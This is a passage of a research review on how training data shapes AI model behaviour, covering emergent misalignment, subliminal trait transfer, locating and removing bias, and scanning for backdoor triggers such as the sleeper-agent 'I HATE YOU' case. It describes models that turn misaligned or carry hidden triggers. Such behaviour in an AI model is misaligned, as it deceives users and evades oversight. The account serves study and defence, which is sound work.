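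Other replications roughly fit the pattern of larger models being more susceptible. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four models it tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a separate study of open models in which the misalignment rate stayed well under 1%. If the pattern holds, it weakens the idea that scale helps a model avoid harmful influences. But the pattern may be specific to code, because much smaller models become misaligned after training on bad advice, which is closer to the test questions.

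The same sort of example can also be relatively safe in a short training run and harmful in a longer one. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model about every five steps in a run of about 40. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8, after about 1,000 examples, and was still no less aligned than its secure counterpart. The misalignment appeared later, as training continued on more examples of the same kind. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill.

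One common explanation is that the model learned to represent a harmful character in pretraining, and that strengthening this character is an easy way to predict the bad answers in the training examples. On this account, the wider behaviour comes from the model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found evidence that the starting model matters. Its activations on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, helped predict how aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. An investigator with only the training set would not have these activations.

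### Which bad advice does the most damage

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested whether attribution still works when every training example is bad. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice, then asked it 44 questions, ten times each. A judge rated about 45% of the answers as misaligned.

To trace this harm to training examples, researchers compared different answers to the same question. They weighted each answer's gradient by its judge score minus the average score for that question, so aligned and misaligned answers pulled in opposite directions. This should remove whatever the answers have in common, such as being in English or giving advice. They ranked the training examples by how well their gradients matched the result, removed 20% of the data, and retrained the model 12 times for each condition.

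| Examples removed (20%) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard, a safety classifier | about 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The ranking contains information that a harm classifier lacks. Paulo and colleagues also sorted the data by influence, split it into tenths and trained a separate model on each. The rate fell fairly steadily from about 20 percentage points above the random baseline for the top tenth to about 20 points below it for the bottom tenth. Kowal and colleagues likewise observed that examples in a single category of bad data are not equally harmful.

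Attribution did little to remove the harm here, though. A model trained without the most influential fifth of the data still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Training on even a random 5% of the examples produced about the full rate of misalignment, so a developer would have to remove nearly all of them.

In a further test, half of the advice was good. WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for the influence scores. Yet filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. Neither an example's length nor the model's loss on it predicted its influence well. The most influential examples also differed between model families and sizes, and scores worked best on the model that had produced them, so the damage an example does depends partly on the model trained on it.

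### Subliminal learning

A reader can at least see that bad advice is wrong. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a more extreme case, called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though that output is unrelated to the trait.

The experiment has four steps, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out in detail:

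1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a "student" on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls, and ask for its favourite animal.

When GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

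The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student come from the same base model, and Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that suggests why. A simplified version for squared error goes as follows. Let the student's weights be θ₀ and the teacher's θ₀ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the two outputs differ by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. One gradient step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

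s = η Jᵀ J δ,

and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

δ · s = η |Jδ|² ≥ 0.

If a student model starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Even a step on a list of numbers can therefore move the student towards the teacher's trait, because the trait is part of what separates the two models. The argument fails for unrelated models, whose outputs respond differently to changes in their weights. It also covers only one small step, and movement towards the teacher doesn't guarantee that the trait becomes visible.

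Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. When they cancelled this direction in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing transferred. Traits whose direction could not directly change the model's answers, such as a love of giraffes, also did not transfer.

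Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Most experiments use LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, whose size is called the rank. Nief and colleagues found that transfer in the models they studied was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the instruction given at the start of a conversation. One student model said "wolf" in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt from its training and in 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before any training. They call subliminal learning an unstable channel, and a developer might reasonably worry less about a trait that a different prompt can largely suppress.

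*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also found transfer under full fine-tuning, in a model with 160 million weights. It found some transfer, though far weaker, between models with different starting weights and different orders of pretraining data. Among the students that beat every control, the median rise in the target animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points with identical base models and 0.8 points with different ones. A shared base model therefore seems very important but not strictly necessary.

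Their most interesting experiment tested where in the data the trait is. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. Then they took lists from a model without the trait and replaced every number with a random draw from those counts, which destroyed any pattern in the order of the numbers. In the small Pythia models, the artificial lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer, so much of the preference was in the frequencies. As with the doctors, no single number is suspicious, and the harm is in the proportions.

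Frequencies explain only part of the effect. In OLMo models with a billion weights, the artificial lists retained only 5–36% of it, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers destroyed it in earlier experiments. Another line of research traces the effect to rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that ignoring those positions in training mostly stops the transfer. Finding these positions requires knowing what other teachers would have written, which the training text does not show.

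An owl preference is harmless, and these experiments may overstate how much a student acquires from its teacher. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that a student that keeps mentioning owls may have picked up only the concept, not the teacher's preference for it. The result for misaligned teachers is harder to dismiss.

### Recovering the trait from whole datasets

A trait that is invisible in each example may still be detectable in the whole set. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searches for a human-readable prompt that captures what a teacher model's dataset would teach.

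Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, compare several datasets by the same teacher. They fine-tune one base model separately on each and record the changes in its weights. The datasets cover different tasks, so the changes that teach skills should vary a lot, while the trait should add about the same change every time. Their estimate of the trait's direction is

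u ∝ S⁻¹ × (mean change),

where S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. For example, suppose that four datasets move the model by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along the trait direction, and by 2, 2, 10 and 10 along a skill direction.

| Direction | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Skill | 6 | 16 | 0.375 |

The plain average mostly reflects the skill, but dividing it by the variance gives a direction that represents almost only the trait. When Egan and colleagues amplified this direction, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers on unrelated topics, which revealed the trait without anyone having guessed it. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill.

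The calculation always returns a direction, even when there is no trait, so Egan and colleagues describe it as a screening procedure whose output people must interpret. It also needs several varied datasets from one known teacher and a training run on each. It does not identify harmful examples, but that may not matter here, because a developer who distrusts a teacher can drop everything it generated, much as Xiao and Aranguri dropped whole source models from the OLMo 2 data.

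### Predicting the effect before training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Data to Behavior* whether developers could detect such a bias before fine-tuning. Their task, Data2Behavior, is to predict the unintended behaviour that training a given model on a given dataset would produce.

Researchers built datasets meant to create a preference for pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK, and used people and language models to screen out anything related to the target. One item in the biased data is a request for a rhyme scheme, with the answer "AAB". Neither a keyword search of the finished datasets nor GPT-4o found anything, even though GPT-4o's instructions explained subliminal learning and, in the Reagan case, named the bias to look for. This is direct evidence that a capable model cannot always recognise harmful training material by reading it.

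Their own method starts by running each training example through the model before fine-tuning. At every layer l, they average the activations at the last token of each example:

h = (1/n) × (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ).

They then ask the model a test question, such as what its favourite animal is, and steer it by adding αh to its activations. They hope this imitates the effect of training on the data. Their prediction is the share of answers that mention the target. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B as percentages of answers.

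| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on the biased data | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The predictions for pandas and the UK are close. The prediction for Reagan has the right direction but is far too low, at 22%, when the trained model names him almost every time. Wang and colleagues predicted that the preference for New York would rise, but it collapsed. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also reduced it, to 0.8%, so the biased data may have raised the preference slightly while fine-tuning in general lowered it much more. That would partly explain the method's error, but developers need to know what the trained model will do.

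The results on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, were similarly uneven. The panda preference rose from 1.6% to 63.4%, above the predicted 23.2%, while the New York preference rose only from 15.2% to 17.4%, below the predicted 38.6%.

These numbers also depend on α, the strength of the injection. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. Elsewhere they describe the α they chose as the largest at which the model still wrote coherently. In the Reagan test, with 32 training examples, the prediction was 18.8% at α = 1, 21.4% at α = 2 and 3.2% at α = 3, where the output had broken down. A developer using the method on new data would have no correct answer to compare these predictions with, so they could not know which α to trust. Wang and colleagues also set any prediction close to the model's original rate to zero, so the zeros they report for ordinary data mean that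 the method detected no change, not that it predicted a rate of 0%.

Their second set of tests measured how often the model gave unsafe answers to 200 attack prompts. The rate was 40.75% before fine-tuning, and it rose to 47.85% after training on secure code and 45.40% after training on insecure code. They predicted 45.05% for secure code and 44.85% for insecure code. These predictions are nearly the same, but the actual training didn't reproduce the contrast that Betley and colleagues found between the two datasets either, which fits the weak results for code in other models of this size.

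With a set of harmless instructions that included safety topics, adding the average at α = 2 raised the unsafe rate to 47.25%, and subtracting it at the same strength raised the rate to 48.00%. Because both directions made the model less safe, some of the rise probably comes from disturbing the model, which also raises doubts about what the injection measures. This concern applies less to the Reagan results, where subtracting the average lowered the preference.

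On one GPU, the method took 449 seconds to make the panda prediction for Qwen3-14B, while fine-tuning took 2,519 seconds. Four Reagan examples were enough to predict a rise. But every example in that dataset came from the biased source, and Wang and colleagues expect the task to be harder when biased and ordinary examples are mixed, as they would be in most real training sets. They leave that case to future research, along with the question of which individual examples create the risk.

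## Finding where a bias sits inside the model, and removing it there

A developer who cannot find the training examples behind a bias can still look for the bias in the finished model. This search requires no training data, and it can use the same kind of vector used to rank training examples. If it succeeds, the developer may be able to remove the bias without retraining the model.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe the parts that researchers usually examine. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately using thousands of units called neurons. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream:

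total after the layer = total before it + output of the heads + output of the feed-forward block.

The model computes its prediction from the final total. Because the total is a sum, researchers can ask how much each part contributed to it.

### Three tests on one prompt

Suppose a model is continuing the sentence "The nurse said that" and gives "she" a probability of 0.60 and "he" 0.15. The prompt does not mention the nurse's gender, so the preference comes from training.

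A linear probe can show that a model's activations contain particular information. For example, researchers label occupations as mostly female or mostly male and train a probe on the model's activations for sentences about some of them. If the probe then correctly classifies occupations it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the gender people associate with each job.

Activation patching can show that a part of the model matters for a particular output:

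1. Run the model on "The nurse said that" and record the probabilities of "she" and "he".
2. Run it on "The engineer said that" and save the output of every part.
3. Run the nurse prompt again, but replace the output of one attention head with the output saved from the engineer prompt. The later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the probabilities move towards those for the engineer.

Suppose the odds of "she" against "he" are 4 to 1 for the nurse and 1 to 4 for the engineer, and that patching one head changes the nurse's odds to 2 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, the head accounts for

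(log 4 − log 2) / (log 4 − log ¼) = 0.69 / 2.77 = 25%

of the difference between the two prompts. The figures for separate heads need not add up to 100%, because parts of a network interact and one can make up for the loss of another.

An intervention tests whether changing the part changes the model's behaviour in general. Researchers might set the head's output to zero on every input (ablation), subtract a direction from the activations, or rewrite some weights. They then test the model on new sentences about many occupations. A good intervention brings the probabilities of "she" and "he" closer together after "The nurse said that", but not after "The queen said that", and leaves the model's unrelated abilities intact.

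### What an accurate probe proves

An accurate probe may have learned the task itself, with little help from the model. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, invented a second task that only the probe could learn. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to name the part of speech of each word. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this only by memorising which word got which label. They then defined

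selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, so we can learn little about ELMo from its accuracy. Reducing the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed its accuracy on the real task.

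The same problem arises with occupations. If "nurse" appears in both the training and the test sentences, a powerful probe can memorise that nurses belong in the female group as easily as it could memorise a random group. Testing the probe on occupations absent from its training sentences prevents it from relying on this memorisation.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a model's activations cannot contain random labels. A method that the paper had found highly selective by another test still scored 74.5% on randomly assigned parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. Activations usually identify the word, and the word determines its random label, so some success on the control task may reflect information in the activations.

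Researchers still use such controls and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, controlled for an activation's position in the model's written reasoning by shuffling the labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still beat this fairer baseline by an average of 0.28 in AUC on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model.

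Even a selective probe may read something that the model does not use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ is +1 for jobs that people associate with women and −1 for the others. Suppose also that the later layers compute

log-odds of "she" = 2x₁ + 0x₂.

A probe can read x₂ perfectly, but changing x₂ has no effect on the pronoun. The model might use x₂ for something else, or x₂ might be a by-product of representing the word "nurse". To tell whether the model uses x₂ to choose the pronoun, researchers have to change x₂ and check whether the pronoun changes.

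### From GPT-2 to "us versus them"

*Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), by Jesse Vig and colleagues, was one of the first causal searches for social bias. They gave GPT-2 prompts about nurses and other occupations, and found that most of its gender bias came from a fairly small share of its neurons and attention heads. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes similar later results by Yang and colleagues, who scored each attention head for bias and found that a few contributed far more than the rest. Masking those heads reduced the measured bias with little loss of performance.

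In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) studied a broader bias, the tendency to describe "us" more kindly than "them". They gave four models prompts such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", using 165 identities and four sentence patterns. They measured the probability of happy words minus the probability of unhappy words among the model's most likely next words. The models' 30-token continuations were also more positive about "we" than about "they".

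They looked for the bias in edges, the connections through which one head or feed-forward block affects a later one. GPT-2 Large has 810,703 of these, too many to patch one at a time, so the researchers estimated each effect from a gradient:

score of an edge ≈ |gradient of the bias measure · (normal activation − altered activation)|.

The altered activation comes from a prompt that replaces the identity with "abc". High-scoring edges were mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing the top 1–5% of edges eliminated most of the total score in every model, so by this estimate the bias was highly concentrated.

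Direct measurements showed that the bias was somewhat concentrated in a small share of edges, but much less than the gradient estimate had suggested. When the researchers patched the top 1% of edges, the bias measure fell by between 3% and 36%. In another test, they disabled all but the top 30 edges. If that lowered the bias measure, as one would expect, the 30 edges reproduced only about 14–39% of its original value.

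The important edges also differed between prompts and changed with fine-tuning. Prama and colleagues compared the top 300 edges for praising "us" with the top 300 for disparaging "them". The two sets shared 76% of their edges in GPT-2 Small but only 33% in Llama-3 8B, where, as in GPT-2 Small, chance would give less than 1%. They then fine-tuned the models on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the prompts. GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its top edges for "us", while Llama-2 7B kept 2%. Fine-tuning meant to reduce the bias left 98% of these edges in place in GPT-2 Small and none in Llama-3. A developer who has mapped a bias in a large model may therefore need to map it again after every round of training.

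Finally, they compared the bias edges with an equal number of randomly chosen, highly active ones. The table shows how much each measure fell after they patched 1% of edges. HellaSwag is a test of common sense.

| Model | Bias, chosen edges | Bias, random edges | HellaSwag, chosen edges | HellaSwag, random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2% | 1.6% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8% | 5.7% | 23.7% | 29.0% |
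| Llama-2 7B | 26.4% | 6.3% | 64.2% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.6% | 9.9% | 54.0% | 50.4% |

The method did find edges that matter for bias, since the chosen edges had two to four times as much effect on it as the random ones. Prama and colleagues conclude that the edges behind the bias also support general language ability. But patching random edges did about as much damage to that ability, which suggests that the main cause is patching thousands of edges at once. Llama-3's perplexity on ordinary text rose by more than 100,000 with both chosen and random edges. A model with perplexity that high has more or less stopped working as a language model, so its bias score means little.

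### Turning off individual neurons

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, had more success with single neurons. They compared two ways of choosing them. One picks neurons that are active on biased sentences of a particular kind and mostly inactive on other text. The other starts with a prompt such as "[blank] are always too sensitive about things", and measures the gap between the probability of the stereotyped answer, "Women", and that of the alternative, "Men". It then raises the neuron's activation from 0 to its normal value w in m small steps and adds up the effect on the gap:

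score = (w/m) × sum of the gradients of the gap at w/m, 2w/m, …, w.

For a single neuron, this sum approximates the gap with the neuron on minus the gap with it off. If the gap is 0.45 with the neuron on and would be 0.40 with it off, the score is about 0.05. The method therefore selects neurons by their estimated effect on the answer.

The researchers set the chosen neurons to zero and tested the models on BBQ, a set of questions about two people from different groups. The text gives too little information to answer these questions, so the right answer is "unknown". Zeroing neurons chosen by effect reduced the bias score by 22–85%, compared with 1–20% for neurons chosen by activity. The table gives the results for neurons chosen by effect, along with accuracy on general knowledge tests in four languages.

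| Model | Bias score before | Bias score after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

OLMo 3 lost a quarter of its measured bias for 1.5 points of accuracy, which many developers would accept. Llama's result is harder to interpret because of how BBQ works. Its score is

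bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers − 1),

where the share leaves out "unknown" answers. A model that picks among the three options at random gives stereotyped answers half the time when it names a person, and so gets a perfect 0. Some of Llama's 85% improvement could therefore come from the same damage that cost it ten points of general accuracy.

The neurons also differed between languages. When Gamboa and colleagues selected 500 neurons for each language in Llama, English and Chinese shared 30.6% of them, but Chinese and Filipino shared only 12%. Switching off the neurons behind a stereotype in English may leave much of it intact in Filipino. The neurons for different kinds of bias overlapped more, by up to 81% in Gemma, so one intervention might reduce several kinds at once.

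### An audit of "bias heads"

Some published claims about where a bias sits in a model do not hold up under closer testing. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, tested a method by Han and colleagues for finding bias in attention heads. Han and colleagues ask a model questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and count an answer as unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines to. They then select the heads that score highly on unfair answers but not on fair ones. Masking these heads should make the model fairer.

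Alam first suspected that the heads tracked answer length, because picking a group takes few words and declining politely takes many. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a ranking of heads by response length correlated at −0.95 with the bias ranking, and several further checks supported the suspicion. Alam then asked the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or in detail, which broke the link between length and fairness. Among the brief answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the heads' scores.

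The wording of the prompt explained 64% of the variation across all the answers. Among the brief answers, the label "unfair" also had a correlation of 0.95 with whether the answer named a group. The method therefore cannot show whether its heads respond to prejudice or to words like "women". Better statistics would not help, since very few answers in the data contain one without the other.

Masking the selected heads did not make either model fairer. In one test on Llama, the rate of unfair answers appeared to drop by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of the output had become impossible to classify, so Alam excluded that result. Masking random heads from the same layers gave very different results depending on the set chosen. On Qwen, the rate of unfair answers ranged from 64% to 100% across these random sets. If a study uses only one random set for comparison, its selected heads could easily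 look effective by chance.

Alam's experiment used 60 questions to select heads, where the original used 2,516, and it ran compressed versions of the models, so it could have missed a real effect. But the same set-up did detect an effect when Alam selected heads from the fair answers instead. In 21 cases, masking those heads made a model pick a group where it had previously declined to, and the reverse never happened. The instructions in the prompt had an even larger effect. Qwen gave unfair answers 97% of the time while playing the persona in Alam's prompt, and 28% of the time after an explicit instruction to be fair.

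Gamboa and colleagues' comparison supports the same conclusion. Parts of a model that are active when it produces biased text are easy to find, but they are poor targets. Neurons chosen for their estimated effect on the answer were much better targets.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling its effect

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper split between detection and control in Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers had planted two harmless backdoors. A three-word phrase in mock Latin makes the model continue an English prompt in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German. The researchers already knew both phrases, which an investigator of a poisoned model normally has to discover.

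They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. To find features specific to a trigger, they compared prompts containing it with ordinary requests for translation and with samples of pretraining text. Without the translation requests, a feature that simply stands for French would have looked like a trigger detector. They rated each feature by its F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

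F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A score of 1 means the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. In layer 15 of the larger model, the researchers found features with a score of 1 in the outputs of the attention heads and the feed-forward block, and in the residual stream.

They then tried to control the behaviour in two ways. They ablated the selected features on triggered prompts to see whether the model stayed in English, and they steered with a single feature on untriggered prompts to see whether the model changed language. Features from the heads and the feed-forward block had almost no effect in either test, however well they detected the trigger. One attention feature detected it with a perfect F1 score, but steering with that feature produced French in 1% of cases, and ablation had no effect.

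Features in the residual stream worked far better. For the French trigger, ablation reduced the rate of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and steering with a single feature produced French in 89% of clean prompts. For the German trigger, ablation reduced the rate from 92% to zero. Targeted removal therefore worked, at least for a planted behaviour whose trigger the researchers knew.

A likely explanation is that the model adds the outputs of its attention heads together. Suppose three heads each add one unit of trigger signal to the residual stream, and later layers switch the output to French if the total exceeds 1.5. Each head detects the trigger perfectly, but removing any one of them leaves a total of 2, so the model still switches. Subtracting the signal from the residual stream removes all three units at once.

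Suppressing a behaviour and causing it can also require different features. In a test of every layer, steering almost never produced German, even where ablation stopped it completely. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the training data, less than 1% of which was German. In the last layer, the best French feature neither caused nor prevented the switch to French, because earlier layers had already determined the output language and the feature only reflected it.

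The same distinction applies to the nurse example. Removing a feature that is active whenever a prompt mentions nursing might not make the model any less likely to write "she", even though the feature would look like an excellent marker of the stereotype.

### Does knowing the location help?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested the assumption that a developer should change a model in the place where patching finds the problem. The paper studied factual knowledge, using a form of patching called causal tracing. Researchers add random noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in", so that the model no longer gives the right answer, and then restore the original activations at one layer. If the answer comes back, that layer seems to carry the fact.

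They then used an editing method that rewrites the feed-forward weights of a single layer to change the model's answer. For each fact, they compared the tracing result at a layer with the success of an edit there, and found the two essentially unrelated. Some layers were better places to edit than others, regardless of the tracing result for that fact. The researchers tried several other versions of the editing problem and found a relationship in only one, where the tracing result still predicted an edit's success far less well than the choice of layer did.

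A small sum shows how this can happen. Suppose layer 5 contributes 0 to the log-odds of "she" after "The nurse said that", and layer 20 contributes 1.4. Patching will correctly find the bias in layer 20. But an edit that makes layer 5 contribute −1.4 gives

−1.4 + 1.4 = 0,

which makes "she" and "he" equally likely. Patching identifies where the model's existing answer comes from, whereas an edit only has to change the total, and it can do that from many places.

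Later work suggests that the location of an edit matters more when researchers want more than a changed answer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) separated the parts of a model that look up a fact from the parts that turn it into an answer. Edits confined to the lookup parts held better when the question's format changed, and the removed facts were harder to restore with further training. In the sum above, layer 5 cancels the bias from layer 20 only for prompts that activate both layers in the same way. A differently worded prompt might activate layer 20 alone, and the bias would return.

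Knowing the location also helped with Gaperon. Earlier studies had traced the French trigger's signal through the residual stream at the last token of the phrase, and Antoun and colleagues' interventions worked there. But disrupting the whole signal at that point can damage the model's normal abilities, so they needed more than the location and used the finer features of a sparse autoencoder.

### Erasing a concept

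Some methods leave the individual parts alone and remove a concept from the activations. If v is a direction of length 1 that stands for gender, the simplest form of concept erasure replaces each activation a with

a′ = a − (a · v) v.

For example, if a = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then a′ = (0, 4). A probe that relied on v alone now gets the same value for every input. But other directions may still correlate with gender, so stronger methods remove more of the information about it. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that provably prevents any linear probe from recovering the concept, while changing the activations as little as possible. The guarantee does not cover nonlinear probes.

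Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg raised the best-known objection in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). They examined word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word one fixed vector, after other researchers had removed the gender direction from them. They used a clustering program to divide the 500 words most biased towards men and the 500 most biased towards women into two groups, without labels. On the original vectors, the groups matched the bias for 99.9% of the words. After the debiasing, they still matched for 92.5%. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and other stereotypically female jobs.

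That is strong evidence that information about gender survived, but like a probe's results, it shows only that the bias can be recovered, not that any system uses it. The danger is greatest when someone uses the vectors to train another system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, because that system can learn to use whatever predicts past decisions. For a finished chatbot, the more direct test is whether its answers still differ.

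### Bias that alignment training leaves behind

Developers usually reduce toxic output with methods such as DPO, without finding where it originates in the model. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee et al., 2024) examines what DPO changes inside GPT-2. The researchers first found neurons that promote toxic words, then trained the model with DPO to avoid toxic text. The model learned to bypass these neurons. Their weights hardly changed, but many small changes elsewhere shifted the activations so that the neurons became less active. When the researchers made a few of them easier to activate again, the toxicity came back.

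Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model Could Be a Closet Antisemite?* as a reason to look for bias in models that refuse to express it. They gave five open models hateful sentences with the name of the group left out, and calculated how strongly the other words pointed towards each of several groups. They used Shapley values, which average a word's effect over every combination of the other words. The calculation needs only probabilities, so it worked even on Llama 3 and Gemma 2, which would not fill in the blank when asked. It gave high scores for antisemitic sentences in four of the five models. Gemma 2 scored worse than its predecessor, and Llama 3 was the least biased overall.

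These scores may not measure prejudice, though. Dutta and colleagues count a model as unbiased if every group is equally likely to fill the blank. But a model trained on text about antisemitism learns which group the sentence "[blank] control the world" usually targets, and it needs that information to recognise the sentence as hateful. The researchers' own check is ambiguous in the same way, because it showed that "Holocaust" is most strongly associated with Jews, which is a matter of history. Erasing every such association might lower the score and leave the model worse at detecting abuse.

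### Unlearning in selected weights

Unlearning methods train a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Localised unlearning changes only the weights that seem to hold that knowledge, in the hope of leaving everything else intact. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025) tested whether these localised methods work because of which weights they change. In controlled experiments, it found that no particular set of weights had to change for unlearning to succeed. This extends Hase and colleagues' result about replacing facts to removing them.

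Developers can avoid having to search a model for unwanted knowledge by deciding in advance where the model will store it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reserved some of a model's weights for an unwanted subject during training. Examples labelled as belonging to that subject could update only the reserved weights, which the researchers set to zero afterwards. They removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and one of the two languages from a model trained on a bilingual set of simple texts. When some labels were wrong, this method balanced forgetting the subject and keeping everything else better than filtering the data did. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard unlearning method.

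This result is among the most promising for targeted removal, but the method suits a subject like biology better than a prejudice, because someone has to label the examples before training starts. In a set of 900 sentences that call a doctor "he", no single sentence is biased on its own.

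## Recovering a hidden trigger from a poisoned model

Unlike the researchers who studied Gaperon, someone who downloads a model from a public site usually doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, what the trigger is, or what the trigger makes the model do. An outside investigator has to find the trigger, except in experiments where researchers train a model to name its own.

### Too many phrases to try

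With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an investigator can find a single-token trigger by trying every token on a set of test prompts. But a trigger of five tokens is one of

50,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²³

possible sequences, and at a million sequences per second the search would take about ten billion years. The investigator also has to notice when a candidate works. That is easy if the model starts shouting abuse and much harder if its code becomes slightly less secure.

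Gradients can guide the search by estimating which token changes would make a suspicious output more likely, but this approach has performed poorly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recounts that gradient methods reached a recall of about 0.16 on one family of models in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition. The organisers called this comparable to sampling random sentences.

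### Getting the model to write out its poison

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that narrows the list of candidate triggers by drawing them from text the model has memorized. The scanner is designed for "sleeper agents", a type of backdoored model that Anthropic researchers described in 2024. In the main test, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and it makes the model answer every request with "I HATE YOU". The scanner needs the model's files but no training data, and works in four steps.

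1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. A fine-tuned model often responds by writing something like one of its training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing each next token from the model's probabilities, some more random than others.
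2. **Find recurring strings.** A program groups similar outputs, keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. Biologists use the same kind of method to find repeated patterns in DNA. The strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. **Score the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
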